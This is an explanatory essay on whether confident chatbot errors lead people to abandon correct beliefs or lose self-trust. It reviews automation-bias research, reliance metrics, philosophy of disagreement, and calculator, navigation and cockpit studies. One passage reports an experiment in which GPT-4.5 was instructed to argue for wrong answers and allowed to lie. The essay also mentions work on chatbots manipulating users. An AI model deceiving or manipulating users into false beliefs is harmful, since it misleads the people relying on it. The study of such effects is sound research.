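# Confident AI errors and people's trust in their own judgment

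## What does it mean to lose trust in your own judgment to a machine?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. They answer most questions fluently, and their wrong answers often have the same assured tone as their correct ones. A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) want to know whether these errors make people give up correct beliefs, and whether those people rely less on their own judgment afterwards. There is a lot of research on the first question and much less on the second, and it is easy to mistake evidence that people gave up a correct answer for evidence of lasting self-doubt.

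In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology undergraduates at an American university whether a bathtub filled to the brim, with a big block of ice floating in it, overflows when the ice melts. It doesn't, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and the meltwater takes up exactly that space.

Suppose a student gets this right and says she is 95% sure, which was the average for the questions used in the last stage of the researchers' third experiment. She then chats for up to five minutes with an AI advisor. The advisor is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers have instructed it to argue for the wrong answer and allowed it to lie. It tells her the tub will overflow and responds to each of her objections. When asked again, she answers that the tub will overflow. Across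 all the questions, participants switched to the wrong answer in 42% of these conversations. That figure doesn't predict how often people would switch in everyday use, because a chatbot that errs by accident has not been instructed to argue for the wrong answer.

### Changing an answer, doubting it, doubting oneself

All we know for certain is that this student changed her answer. She may now believe that the tub overflows. She may also be going along with that answer because she thinks the advisor knows more physics than she does, or because she wants the conversation to end. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, so she lost no money by conceding.

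A person's confidence in their original answer can change even when the answer doesn't, so Jones and colleagues recorded the two separately, before and after each conversation. They placed both on one scale from −100 (certain of the person's own answer, when the advisor disagrees) to +100 (certain of the advisor's answer), and measured the shift as half the change in score. A student who goes from 95% sure of "no" to 85% sure of "yes" moves from −95 to +85, a shift of 90 points. Another student might also start 95% sure of "no" and keep that answer, but end up only 55% sure of it. She has shifted 20 points towards the advisor, which wouldn't show up in a study that recorded only answers.

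Answer confidence can also be misread. It measures how sure a person is of the answer they just gave, whoever it came from, so it can rise while their original belief collapses. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The rise in confidence doesn't show that people had come to trust their own judgment more, because mostly they had become sure of something the chatbot told them.

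Self-trust, a person's general reliance on their own memory, reasoning and perception, is broader than either of these, and one conversation about a bathtub reveals very little about it. The student can give way because she now rates the chatbot higher, while trusting herself as much as she did before. Whether she is right to give way depends on how often the chatbot is right when they disagree. To show a loss of self-trust, a researcher would have to find it where the chatbot is absent. For example, some weeks later the student might be less sure of her unaided answers on other subjects, or start looking up things she used to settle alone, without having become any worse at them. Jones and colleagues measured beliefs in a single session, straight after each conversation, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens.

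Losing confidence in a right answer is harmful, but losing some confidence can be an improvement for someone who was overconfident. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. A well-calibrated person who says "70% sure" a hundred times is right about seventy times. In the same study, participants were about 64% confident on average and right 49% of the time. They were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so these figures don't show how overconfident students are in general, but they do show that some participants were too confident and would have benefited from a little more doubt.

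Human-factors researchers also call trust in a machine "calibrated" when it matches the machine's reliability. A person with calibrated trust can still be a poor judge of their own answers.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. The term comes from aviation. In a 1998 study of pilots, discussed in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), Mosier and colleagues described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people relied on the machine's output instead of carefully looking for information themselves.

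Trusting a machine over one's own judgment leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommends it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no cue came, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a slow drift in altitude because no alarm sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. Both occur with medical software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counted the dangerous prescriptions that participants let through when the software gave no alert and the false alerts they acted on, and compared both with a group that had no software. With chatbots, the familiar error is one of commission, adopting a wrong answer. Errors of omission are harder to notice. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether anything looks wrong in a contract,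 the chatbot finds nothing, and they overlook a clause they would have caught by reading the contract themselves.

Automation bias requires that contrary information be available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when every instrument agrees with it has made a mistake but hasn't shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never check the available evidence (weak automation bias) from people who know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway (strong automation bias). The student with the bathtub seems to be a strong case, because the contrary evidence was in her own head. But that reading only works if she had a reason for her answer. On a question with two options, a pure guess is right half the time, and someone who abandons a lucky guess hasn't given up a belief. This is the best argument for recording confidence alongside the answer.

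Overreliance is following machine advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting machine advice that is right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) uses the older terms misuse and disuse. Some writers fold automation bias into overreliance; Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. It helps to separate the two, because overreliance is an outcome and automation bias is one possible explanation of it. A person who knows nothing about a subject and accepts a wrong answer has over-relied without ignoring any contrary information. Even a sensible habit of taking advice will produce some overreliance, because nobody can see at the time which advice is wrong.

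Underreliance gets less attention, but it can do as much harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, leading to preventable deaths. Underreliance also matters when judging remedies, because a warning that made people reject everything a chatbot told them would eliminate overreliance without helping anyone.

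### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. Participants answer a question alone (the initial answer) and often rate their confidence. They then see a machine's advice, which the researchers know to be right or wrong, and answer again (the final answer). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. Researchers borrowed the design from older work on how people take advice from each other, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces how studies of AI adopted these roles, with the machine as advisor, in a wave that began around 2020.

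The initial answer, the machine's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible combinations, and researchers disagree about which of them to call overreliance. The broad definition counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person was wrong from the start and the machine only confirmed the mistake. The narrower definition, used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), counts only people who began with the correct answer and switched to a wrong one after wrong advice. The paper also draws no conclusion about reliance when the person and the machine agreed at the outset, since the person may have ignored the advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, ten studies use the broad definition and ten use a narrower one that dates from 2023. Two papers can therefore both report "overreliance" while counting different people, and only the narrower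 definition isolates those who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Some studies show participants the question and the advice together, without first asking for their own answer. If a participant in such a study answers wrongly after wrong advice, she may have known the right answer and dropped it, she may have been wrong all along, or she may never have formed a view because she saw the machine's answer before she started thinking. A comparison group that works without AI helps a good deal. If, hypothetically, 80% of that group are right and only 50% of the people who saw wrong advice are, the advice did harm. But a comparison between groups can't show directly that any particular person held a correct belief and gave it up.

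The one-step design still has the advantage of resembling ordinary use. People mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, as Jones and colleagues point out, and many will type the question before attempting an answer. Making participants answer first is slightly artificial, but it is the only way to record a correct belief before the chatbot can influence it.

### Measuring the change

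When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice pulled someone. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a person guesses that a drive is 100 kilometres, a chatbot gives 200, and the person settles on 150, the weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 50 / 100 = 0.5. The person moved halfway to the chatbot's answer. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the chatbot's answer equals the initial guess, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

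The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether that influence did any harm. If the drive really is 200 kilometres, the person has halved their error. If it is 100, they have given up a perfect answer. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, the more informative measure is how often people who were right at first switch to a wrong answer after getting wrong advice. Some would switch even without the advice, because people who are unsure change their minds back and forth. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance baseline of (1 − c) / 2, where c is initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 50% for someone with no confidence, about 40% at 21% confidence, and 2.5% at 95%. A switching rate of 40% would therefore be close to chance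 for people who were nearly guessing, but far above it for people who were almost certain.

Accuracy is still the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Some research measures only whether a person and a machine together do better than the person alone. In an invented example that shows what this comparison leaves out, a woman answers ten questions, sees a chatbot's answers, and answers all ten again.

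| Questions | Her initial answer | Chatbot's advice | Her final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | wrong | three correct answers lost |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | one correct answer kept |
| 5–6 | right | right | right | no change |
| 7–10 | wrong | right | right | four errors corrected |

Her score rose from six to seven. The chatbot alone would have scored six, so the pair did better than either would have separately, and in a study of joint accuracy that would rightly count as a gain. But the chatbot gave her wrong advice four times when she already had the correct answer, and she switched to the wrong answer three of those times, a rate of 75%.

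Even that figure depends on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides the same three losses by the number of cases in which person and machine initially disagreed. There are eight of those here, since questions 7 to 10 also count, so the result is 37.5%. A more accurate chatbot would lower this second figure by giving her fewer chances to go wrong, even if she still gave up three out of every four correct answers it challenged.

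A stubborn man might start with the same ten answers and see the same advice. He keeps all six of his correct answers, accepts the chatbot's correction on question 7 and rejects its corrections on 8, 9 and 10. His problem is underreliance. He also finishes with seven out of ten, so the two people would look the same in a study that reported only accuracy.

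## When is it reasonable to give way to a confident machine?

The woman in the invented example disagreed with the chatbot on eight questions, and each of them was right on four. Without other evidence, she had no reason to prefer either answer. Switching to an answer that turns out to be wrong can therefore be reasonable, depending on how likely the person was to be right given that the machine disagreed.

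### The chance of being right when the machine disagrees

Take a question with two possible answers. Let p be the person's chance of being right and a the machine's, and assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the person is right and the machine wrong is p(1 − a), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − p)a. The person's share of the total is:

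chance that the person is right, given disagreement = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

This falls below one half when p(1 − a) < (1 − p)a, which simplifies to p < a. A person who wants to be right should therefore switch only when the machine is more accurate than she is.

If a person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, her chance of being right when they disagree is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and she should switch to the machine's answer. If she is right 95% of the time, her chance is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68, and she should keep her answer, but her confidence in it should fall from 95% to about 68%. A fall in confidence after wrong advice therefore doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

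Over a thousand questions, the person who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the machine on about 260. If she always gave way, she would correct 180 errors and lose 80 correct answers, raising her score from 80% to 90%, even though she would switch to a wrong answer every time the machine wrongly challenged her. If she instead kept her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she would score only 85%. A high switching rate in an experiment therefore doesn't show that participants behaved unreasonably, unless we also know how accurate they could reasonably have believed themselves and the machine to be.

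### What the simple sum leaves out

The relevant accuracy is the machine's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about local bus routes. Someone who is right about those routes 80% of the time has a 73% chance of being right when the chatbot contradicts her, so she would be foolish to switch because of its overall accuracy.

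Her own p has to be calibrated too. If she disagrees with a 90% accurate machine and puts 0.95 into the formula, it gives her a 0.68 chance of being right. The most confident answers in the bathtub experiment were right 55% of the time, and putting in 0.55 gives her a 0.12 chance. An overconfident person can therefore do the calculation correctly and still keep an answer she should drop.

When a person and a chatbot tend to make the same errors, the rule about when to switch stays the same, but their agreement becomes much less reassuring. Suppose the person is right on 80% of questions and the chatbot on 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of questions, and they are right 97% of the time when they agree. If both are wrong on 8%, perhaps because they picked up the same popular misconception, they are right only 91% of the time when they agree, which is barely better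 than the chatbot alone. Someone who asks several chatbots and counts votes has the same problem, since the chatbots have learned from much of the same text.

A machine's stated confidence helps a person decide when to give way only if it varies with accuracy. A machine might sound sure on 80 questions out of 100 and get 78 of them right, then hedge on the other 20 and get 12 right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A person who is right 80% of the time on both sets would score 94% by giving way when the machine sounds sure and keeping her own answer when it hedges. If the machine sounded equally sure on all 100 questions, she couldn't tell the two sets apart. Knowing only its overall accuracy, she would do best to give way every time, and she would score 90%.

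Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that helps people notice when a human expert may be wrong. That claim is too strong for chatbots, which sometimes hedge, but hedging is useful only if they do it more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

The formula also leaves out any reasons the machine gives for its answer. A chatbot usually gives some, and a person who can check them may learn enough to settle the question without comparing track records.

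### Conciliatory views

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for human advisors. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. On this view, when a person learns that an advisor disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should equal the chance she would have given herself beforehand of being right in a disagreement of that sort. The formula computes this chance in a simple case. "Beforehand" means setting aside her reasoning about the disputed question, though she may consider circumstances such as how much scratch paper each of them had or how sure each of them felt.

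Elga's main argument concerns two equally good judges who watch horse races and sometimes name different winners. Suppose that each time they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70% sure that the other had made the mistake. After many races, he would be extremely confident that he was the better judge, even though nobody had told him who won. Elga reasonably finds this absurd.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends who regularly split restaurant bills in their heads and, when they have disagreed, have been right equally often. Suppose one gets $43 a head and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. But if one gets $450 a head, which is more than the whole bill, the other needn't lose much confidence in their own answer.

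The difference comes from having a second, more reliable check, not from strong confidence alone. With the $450 bill, he can rely on the fact that no share can exceed the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think his friend has checked this. By contrast, someone can be almost certain that a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost, and should still become far less certain when she adds up the numbers on it and announces a win. A person arguing with a chatbot can likewise give little weight to feeling sure and a lot to having checked the answer in a separate, more reliable way.

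Conciliatory views seem to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion, since some intelligent person always disagrees. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He replies that on complicated moral and political questions, people rarely regard their opponents as equally likely to be right, because they think those opponents are wrong about many related questions too. He accepts that when 99 equally good and independent judges all contradict a person on a sum, their judgment should outweigh hers. That seems right for arithmetic, but his approach is less comfortable as advice for political arguments, where it can justify listening mostly to people who already agree with you.

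Elga also doesn't explain how to judge an advisor's competence, and making that judgment is most of the difficulty for someone using a chatbot.

### Kelly's case for holding firm

Thomas Kelly objects that conciliatory views disregard evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011), he imagines two people with the same evidence. One gives a claim a probability of 0.2, which the evidence supports, and the other gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly reads it, both should move to 0.5, so the person who reasoned well must move as far as the person who reasoned badly. In another case the evidence supports 0.3, but two careless people start at 0.7 and 0.9 and average their estimates to 0.8. Kelly doubts that compromise could make that belief reasonable.

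Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that responding properly to a disagreement is only one part of being rational. The careless pair have responded correctly to one piece of evidence, each other's opinion, but their belief is still unreasonable because they mishandled the rest of the evidence. This answers the objection that the original evidence has become irrelevant, but it is still odd to ask the person who got it right to move to 0.5.

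Philosophers use the label "steadfast" for views that let people keep their confidence, but Kelly's position is more moderate than the label might suggest. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and then hears from every colleague that it is unsound. She should become less certain, because their verdict is evidence that she made a mistake, even though it happens to be misleading. The proof still counts, though, because what she should believe depends on the original evidence together with everyone's opinions. Kelly calls this the total evidence view.

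It suits the bathtub case well. A student who can explain why the tub doesn't overflow has something like a small proof, so she should hold on to her answer more firmly than a student who guessed.

Bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning. Kelly admits this and replies that two beliefs can feel the same without being equally justified. That is a reasonable reply, but someone who has to decide now can't look up the correct answer. An experimenter who knows that the tub won't overflow can easily say that the student should have held firm. It is fairer to ask what she could have checked, such as whether she could explain her answer and find the faulty step in the chatbot's argument.

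### Authority and self-trust

Linda Zagzebski goes furthest towards deference. She holds that people who recognise an authority should replace their own reasons for or against a claim with the fact that the authority believes it. Her test, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Epistemic Authority*, is whether they conscientiously judge that believing the authority is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own reflection than working it out themselves. She counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense. In her summary of the book, she argues that such deference is compatible with thinking for oneself, because consistent trust in one's own faculties commits one to trusting others.

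The arithmetic gives her some support, since the person who held out in half the disagreements did worse than the one who always gave way. But that result assumed that the person who held out could not tell good advice from bad. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects to discarding all of one's own reasons, and Elga gives an example of why. If a forecaster he trusts predicts snow, he will expect snow, but if she predicts that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Someone who had discarded all her own reasons could not recognize that the second prediction was absurd.

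Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because users may assume that an accurate system has already considered whatever they know. He would let a user defer to a system that has earned authority unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has information the system plausibly didn't consider. These exceptions are sensible, but they work better for a medical imaging tool with a defined job than for a chatbot that will answer questions about anything, and Lange himself expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea of AI expertise altogether, arguing that predictive accuracy isn't enough to make a system an expert. Even if that is correct, accuracy still determines how likely the system is to be right when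 it and a user disagree.

In *Self-Trust*, Richard Foley treats confidence in one's own intellect as the most fundamental kind of trust in oneself. Nobody can prove that their own faculties are reliable without using them, so some basic trust is unavoidable. According to Christensen, Foley argues that people should also extend some trust to strangers, whose faculties resemble their own. This trust lapses when a stranger disagrees with them, unless they have special reason to think the stranger is well placed to judge.

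Although Foley wasn't writing about machines, his argument implies that trust in a chatbot has to come from its track record. A chatbot's workings don't resemble human faculties in any obvious way, so the presumption in favour of trusting strangers doesn't extend to it.

Christensen objects with an example in which one person's watch reads 4:10 and another's, of the same make and age, reads 4:20. The disagreement is as much evidence that the first watch is slow as that the second is fast, and wearing a watch doesn't make it more accurate. Self-trust also has limits. Foley accepts, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, that a person whose opinions survive her own harshest criticism may still be massively wrong.

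### When many disagreements add up

A single disagreement with a machine is weak evidence about a person's general ability, but a long run of disagreements can be stronger evidence. If the person is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 26% of questions. If she disagrees with the machine at roughly that rate, she has no reason to think less of her own ability.

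Now suppose the machine is right only 60% of the time on the questions she brings, but she believes it is right 90% of the time. They will disagree on 44% of questions. If the machine were 90% accurate, that much disagreement would mean she was right only about 58% of the time, so that is what she concludes, although the true figure is still 80%. Her reasoning is correct, but her false belief about the machine leads her to trust herself far less than she should.

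So confident errors can in principle wear down people's trust in their own judgment even when nobody is being manipulated or foolish. This doesn't show that people actually reason this way, and anyone who regularly finds out which answers were right can correct the mistake.

### Is it gaslighting?

The word "gaslighting" comes from a 1938 play and a 1944 film in which a husband convinces his wife that she can't trust her own perceptions, including that the gas lights are dimming. Some computer scientists now apply the word to chatbots. *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for model-generated language that manipulates users' mindsets.

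On the best-known philosophical account, a chatbot that is merely wrong isn't gaslighting anyone. In *On Gaslighting*, Abramson treats gaslighting as a form of interaction between people in which the gaslighter aims, consciously or not, to undermine someone in a fundamental way. A system that produces a false answer through ordinary error has no such aim. The researchers who instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for wrong answers did have an aim, but it was to change students' answers about physics, not to make them doubt their sanity.

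Spear, in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2020), thinks Abramson focuses so much on the gaslighter's wrongdoing that she underrates how the victim's own reasoning contributes. He still describes the gaslighter as seeking control by undermining the victim's sense of herself as an independent judge. But his criticism makes the comparison with chatbots more interesting, because a victim who treats the gaslighter as a credible witness may be responding to disagreement much as conciliatory philosophers recommend.

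Other philosophers don't think gaslighting requires intent. They discuss a graduate student whose peers explained away, one by one, the incidents that had made her feel excluded because of her gender. This seems like gaslighting to many readers, even though the story doesn't reveal what the peers intended. In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini argues that what matters is that the victim must either reject what the other person tells her or doubt her own basic competence.

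A chatbot could put someone in that position, for example by repeatedly denying that she had typed something she clearly remembers typing. The bathtub conversation is far from that, because the student can concede that she was wrong about melting ice without concluding that her mind is unreliable. She also has much less to lose by rejecting a chatbot's answer than by disbelieving a husband.

Ordinary usage seems to be looser than any of these definitions. Simply Psychology's *Most Young Adults Recognize Gaslighting But Definitions Still Vary* describes a study of 595 University of Sydney students, who were more likely to call a partner's behaviour gaslighting if it was intentional, if it was repeated, or if the victim expressed self-doubt. An accidental chatbot error lacks the first feature and often the other two. "Confident error" is a better name for it, because calling it gaslighting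 assumes damage to self-trust that researchers have yet to demonstrate.

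## What did calculators, satellite navigation and earlier computer systems show?

People followed confident machine errors long before chatbots existed. Calculators and navigation devices present wrong answers in the same digits or voice as right ones. Researchers have studied errors like these since at least the 1980s, often in situations where people could easily have checked the machine's answer. But the researchers seldom asked people for their own answer first, so it can be hard to tell whether someone gave up a correct belief or never formed one.

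### Calculators that show wrong results

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) told undergraduates that they were helping to test a new tutoring program. The students worked on six maths problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students in the first study, the calculator added 15% to the correct result on the third and fifth problems. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. It gave correct results on the other problems, partly so that students would get used to it before it went wrong.

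The researchers scored a student as suspicious on a problem if she typed in the whole calculation, saw the wrong result, and then either entered the correct answer or typed the calculation again, which produced the same error. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21%) showed suspicion, as did 8 of the 109 (7%) who used it for the division. When the program asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned suspecting it.

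Students with a working calculator almost never typed a calculation twice, so the measure detects a reaction to the error. It probably misses some doubts, since a student who thought 60 looked odd but entered it anyway counts as unsuspicious. A student who checked twice and then gave the wrong answer also counts as suspicious, so these rates don't measure how often students kept a correct answer.

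An error of 15% may have been too small to notice. In the second study, with 120 students at another university, the calculator added 120%, so that 1994 − 1942 came out as 114. This time 53 of 87 users (61%) showed suspicion on the subtraction, but only 16 of 110 (15%) did on the division. The study also included two results that break basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator gave −9 × −7 as a negative number, and 42 of 72 users (58%) showed suspicion. It gave 0.5 × 0.9, which is half of 0.9, as 3.45, and only 26 of 99 (26%) showed suspicion.

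The wording of the problem made a big difference in this second study. Half of the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and half saw it as a question about the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. With the 15% error she was 60, an ordinary age for a grandmother, and the wording had no detectable effect. With the 120% error she was 114, and students who had the word problems were much more likely to become suspicious. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that the larger error had no significant effect on students who saw only bare numbers. So a big error isn't enough to alert people unless they also know something that rules it out, as the diner in Christensen's example knows that one person's share can't exceed the whole bill.

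In all three studies, students with higher numeracy (skill with numbers, tested separately) were more likely to show suspicion, but they used the calculator just as much as everyone else. In the third study, the researchers told 122 students that 12 of the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. These students seem to have tried harder, since they scored higher on the numeracy questions than the earlier students, but they weren't significantly more suspicious than the students in the second study. Among calculator users, 53 of 96 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 28 of 94 on the division. Across the studies, students who had become suspicious of the calculator went on using it about as often as the rest.

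Most of these students probably had no answer in mind, so few would have known it was 52 and then given it up. The researchers never asked them for one, and earlier work they cite found that students almost never estimate a result before calculating it. The experiments therefore mainly show people accepting a wrong answer when they could have worked out the right one.

LaCour and colleagues trace the method to a 1984 project on teaching estimation and a 1998 paper by Glasgow and Reys on the calculator's authority in the minds of college students. Both used faulty calculators to see how far highly numerate people defer to the calculator's answers.

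### When the calculator contradicts work done by hand

In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene asked 111 calculus students at four American high schools which answer they would trust if they solved a problem themselves, checked it on a graphing calculator and got a different answer. Sixty students (54%) chose the calculator's answer, 39 (35%) chose their own, and 12 wouldn't commit to either.

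The students' reasons were mostly more mundane than distrust of their own minds. Just over half mentioned careless errors. Those who sided with the calculator tended to worry about slips in their written work, while those who sided with themselves tended to worry about pressing the wrong key. One student had a sensible rule: "If I'm not sure, the calculator. If I'm sure, my answer."

The formula for disagreements shows why both groups could be reasonable. Suppose a student gets 90% of such problems right on paper, and the calculator makes an error once in a thousand problems. When their answers differ, her chance of being right is less than 1%. But the calculator's answer also depends on her typing. If she mistypes one problem in twenty, her chance of being right in a disagreement rises to about 32%. She should still favour the calculator, but she has a good reason to type the problem in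 again first. A student who is more accurate on paper than with the calculator should favour her written answer.

Only 12 students mentioned confidence in their own mathematical ability. Five of them sided with the calculator because they had little confidence, though their teachers rated three of the five among the strong students. *Deciding What to Trust*, an earlier report of the same survey, quotes one student: "Calculator, I have no confidence in my math abilities." These answers are the closest the calculator research comes to showing low self-trust, but they come from a handful of students, and nothing suggests that calculators caused the low confidence. Across the survey, the researchers found no association between the answer students would keep and their teachers' ratings of their ability.

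The survey is also weak because nobody actually faced a conflict. Students may have pictured anything from homework to a timed exam, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do, as with the pilots described below. Teaching may matter too. McCulloch and colleagues cite a classroom study by Doerr and Zangor in which students did not treat the calculator as an authority when their teacher stressed questioning its results.

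### Satellite navigation

Drivers have followed navigation devices into dangerous places. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving personal navigation technology. Missing information about the road, such as its surface or width, contributed to more than 24% of the incidents.

The collection can't show how often drivers follow bad directions, because newspapers report drivers who end up in a lake but not those who see the lake and turn round. It is also hard to tell what the drivers believed. Someone on an unfamiliar road at night usually has no view of her own about the route, so she isn't giving one up when she follows bad directions. But if she can see that the track ahead is flooded and drives on because of the device's instructions, she would be showing automation bias.

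People who always use navigation devices may also get worse at finding their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Heavier users hadn't taken to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that poor navigators were choosing to use it more.

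Thirteen people is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use GPS, so something else about the heavier users could explain the decline. More importantly for the question of self-trust, spatial memory is an ability, not a measure of confidence. A driver who trusts their spatial memory less after it has declined is well calibrated. The researchers didn't look for drivers who had lost confidence without getting any worse.

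### Simulated cockpits

The cockpit is a good place to study automation bias because pilots have both an automated monitor and the instruments to check it against. The best-known experiment is a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) summarises the study, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

In eight simulated flights, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not. Over the 100 events in the flights, the aid failed to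 announce six and also gave six wrong instructions.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. But because the aid helped on most events, they still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students who worked alone.

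On average, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also knew that the gauges were perfect, so they never had a reason to follow the aid over a gauge. The best defence of their behaviour is that checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick task, which needed it constantly. Someone who checks every instruction against the gauges also gets little from having an aid.

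Skitka investigated whether they had seen the gauges and disregarded them, or had not looked, by using written scenarios that showed people both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the researchers varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. People mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also produced averages near zero.

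In the car and nuclear scenarios, people showed a different bias. When one source recommended acting and the other implied that nothing was wrong, they leaned towards acting, whichever source recommended it. In the flight experiments, the aid usually called for action, so some of the apparent deference to the computer may have been a preference for acting.

Skitka concludes that people in the flight task made errors because they failed to check, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. That seems the most likely explanation, although choosing between two stated percentages at a desk is much easier than watching gauges while steering. But failing to check can't be the whole explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites human-factors experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. The researchers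 call this "looking but not seeing".

Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded them beforehand that an engine fire has five indicators besides the automated warning message. When the system displayed a false fire message, nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had acted against a correct general belief, which they seem to have kept.

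In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that when pilots of highly automated aircraft described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot who remembers seeing other signs of fire will think that she checked and that her judgment was sound. If that is common, people who follow a confident error may trust their own judgment as much as before, when they should trust it a little less.

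Skitka also tested some remedies with 144 students on the flight task. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to people beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.8 out of six with ordinary training to 2.6, but didn't change how many unannounced events they missed.

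### Software that advises doctors

Some medical research directly counts how often people reverse correct decisions. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed studies of software that helps people make decisions, mainly clinical ones. She combined the trials that could be compared and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% relative to no advice. In the raw totals from four trials, people made wrong decisions in about 54% of cases with wrong advice and 42% with no advice.

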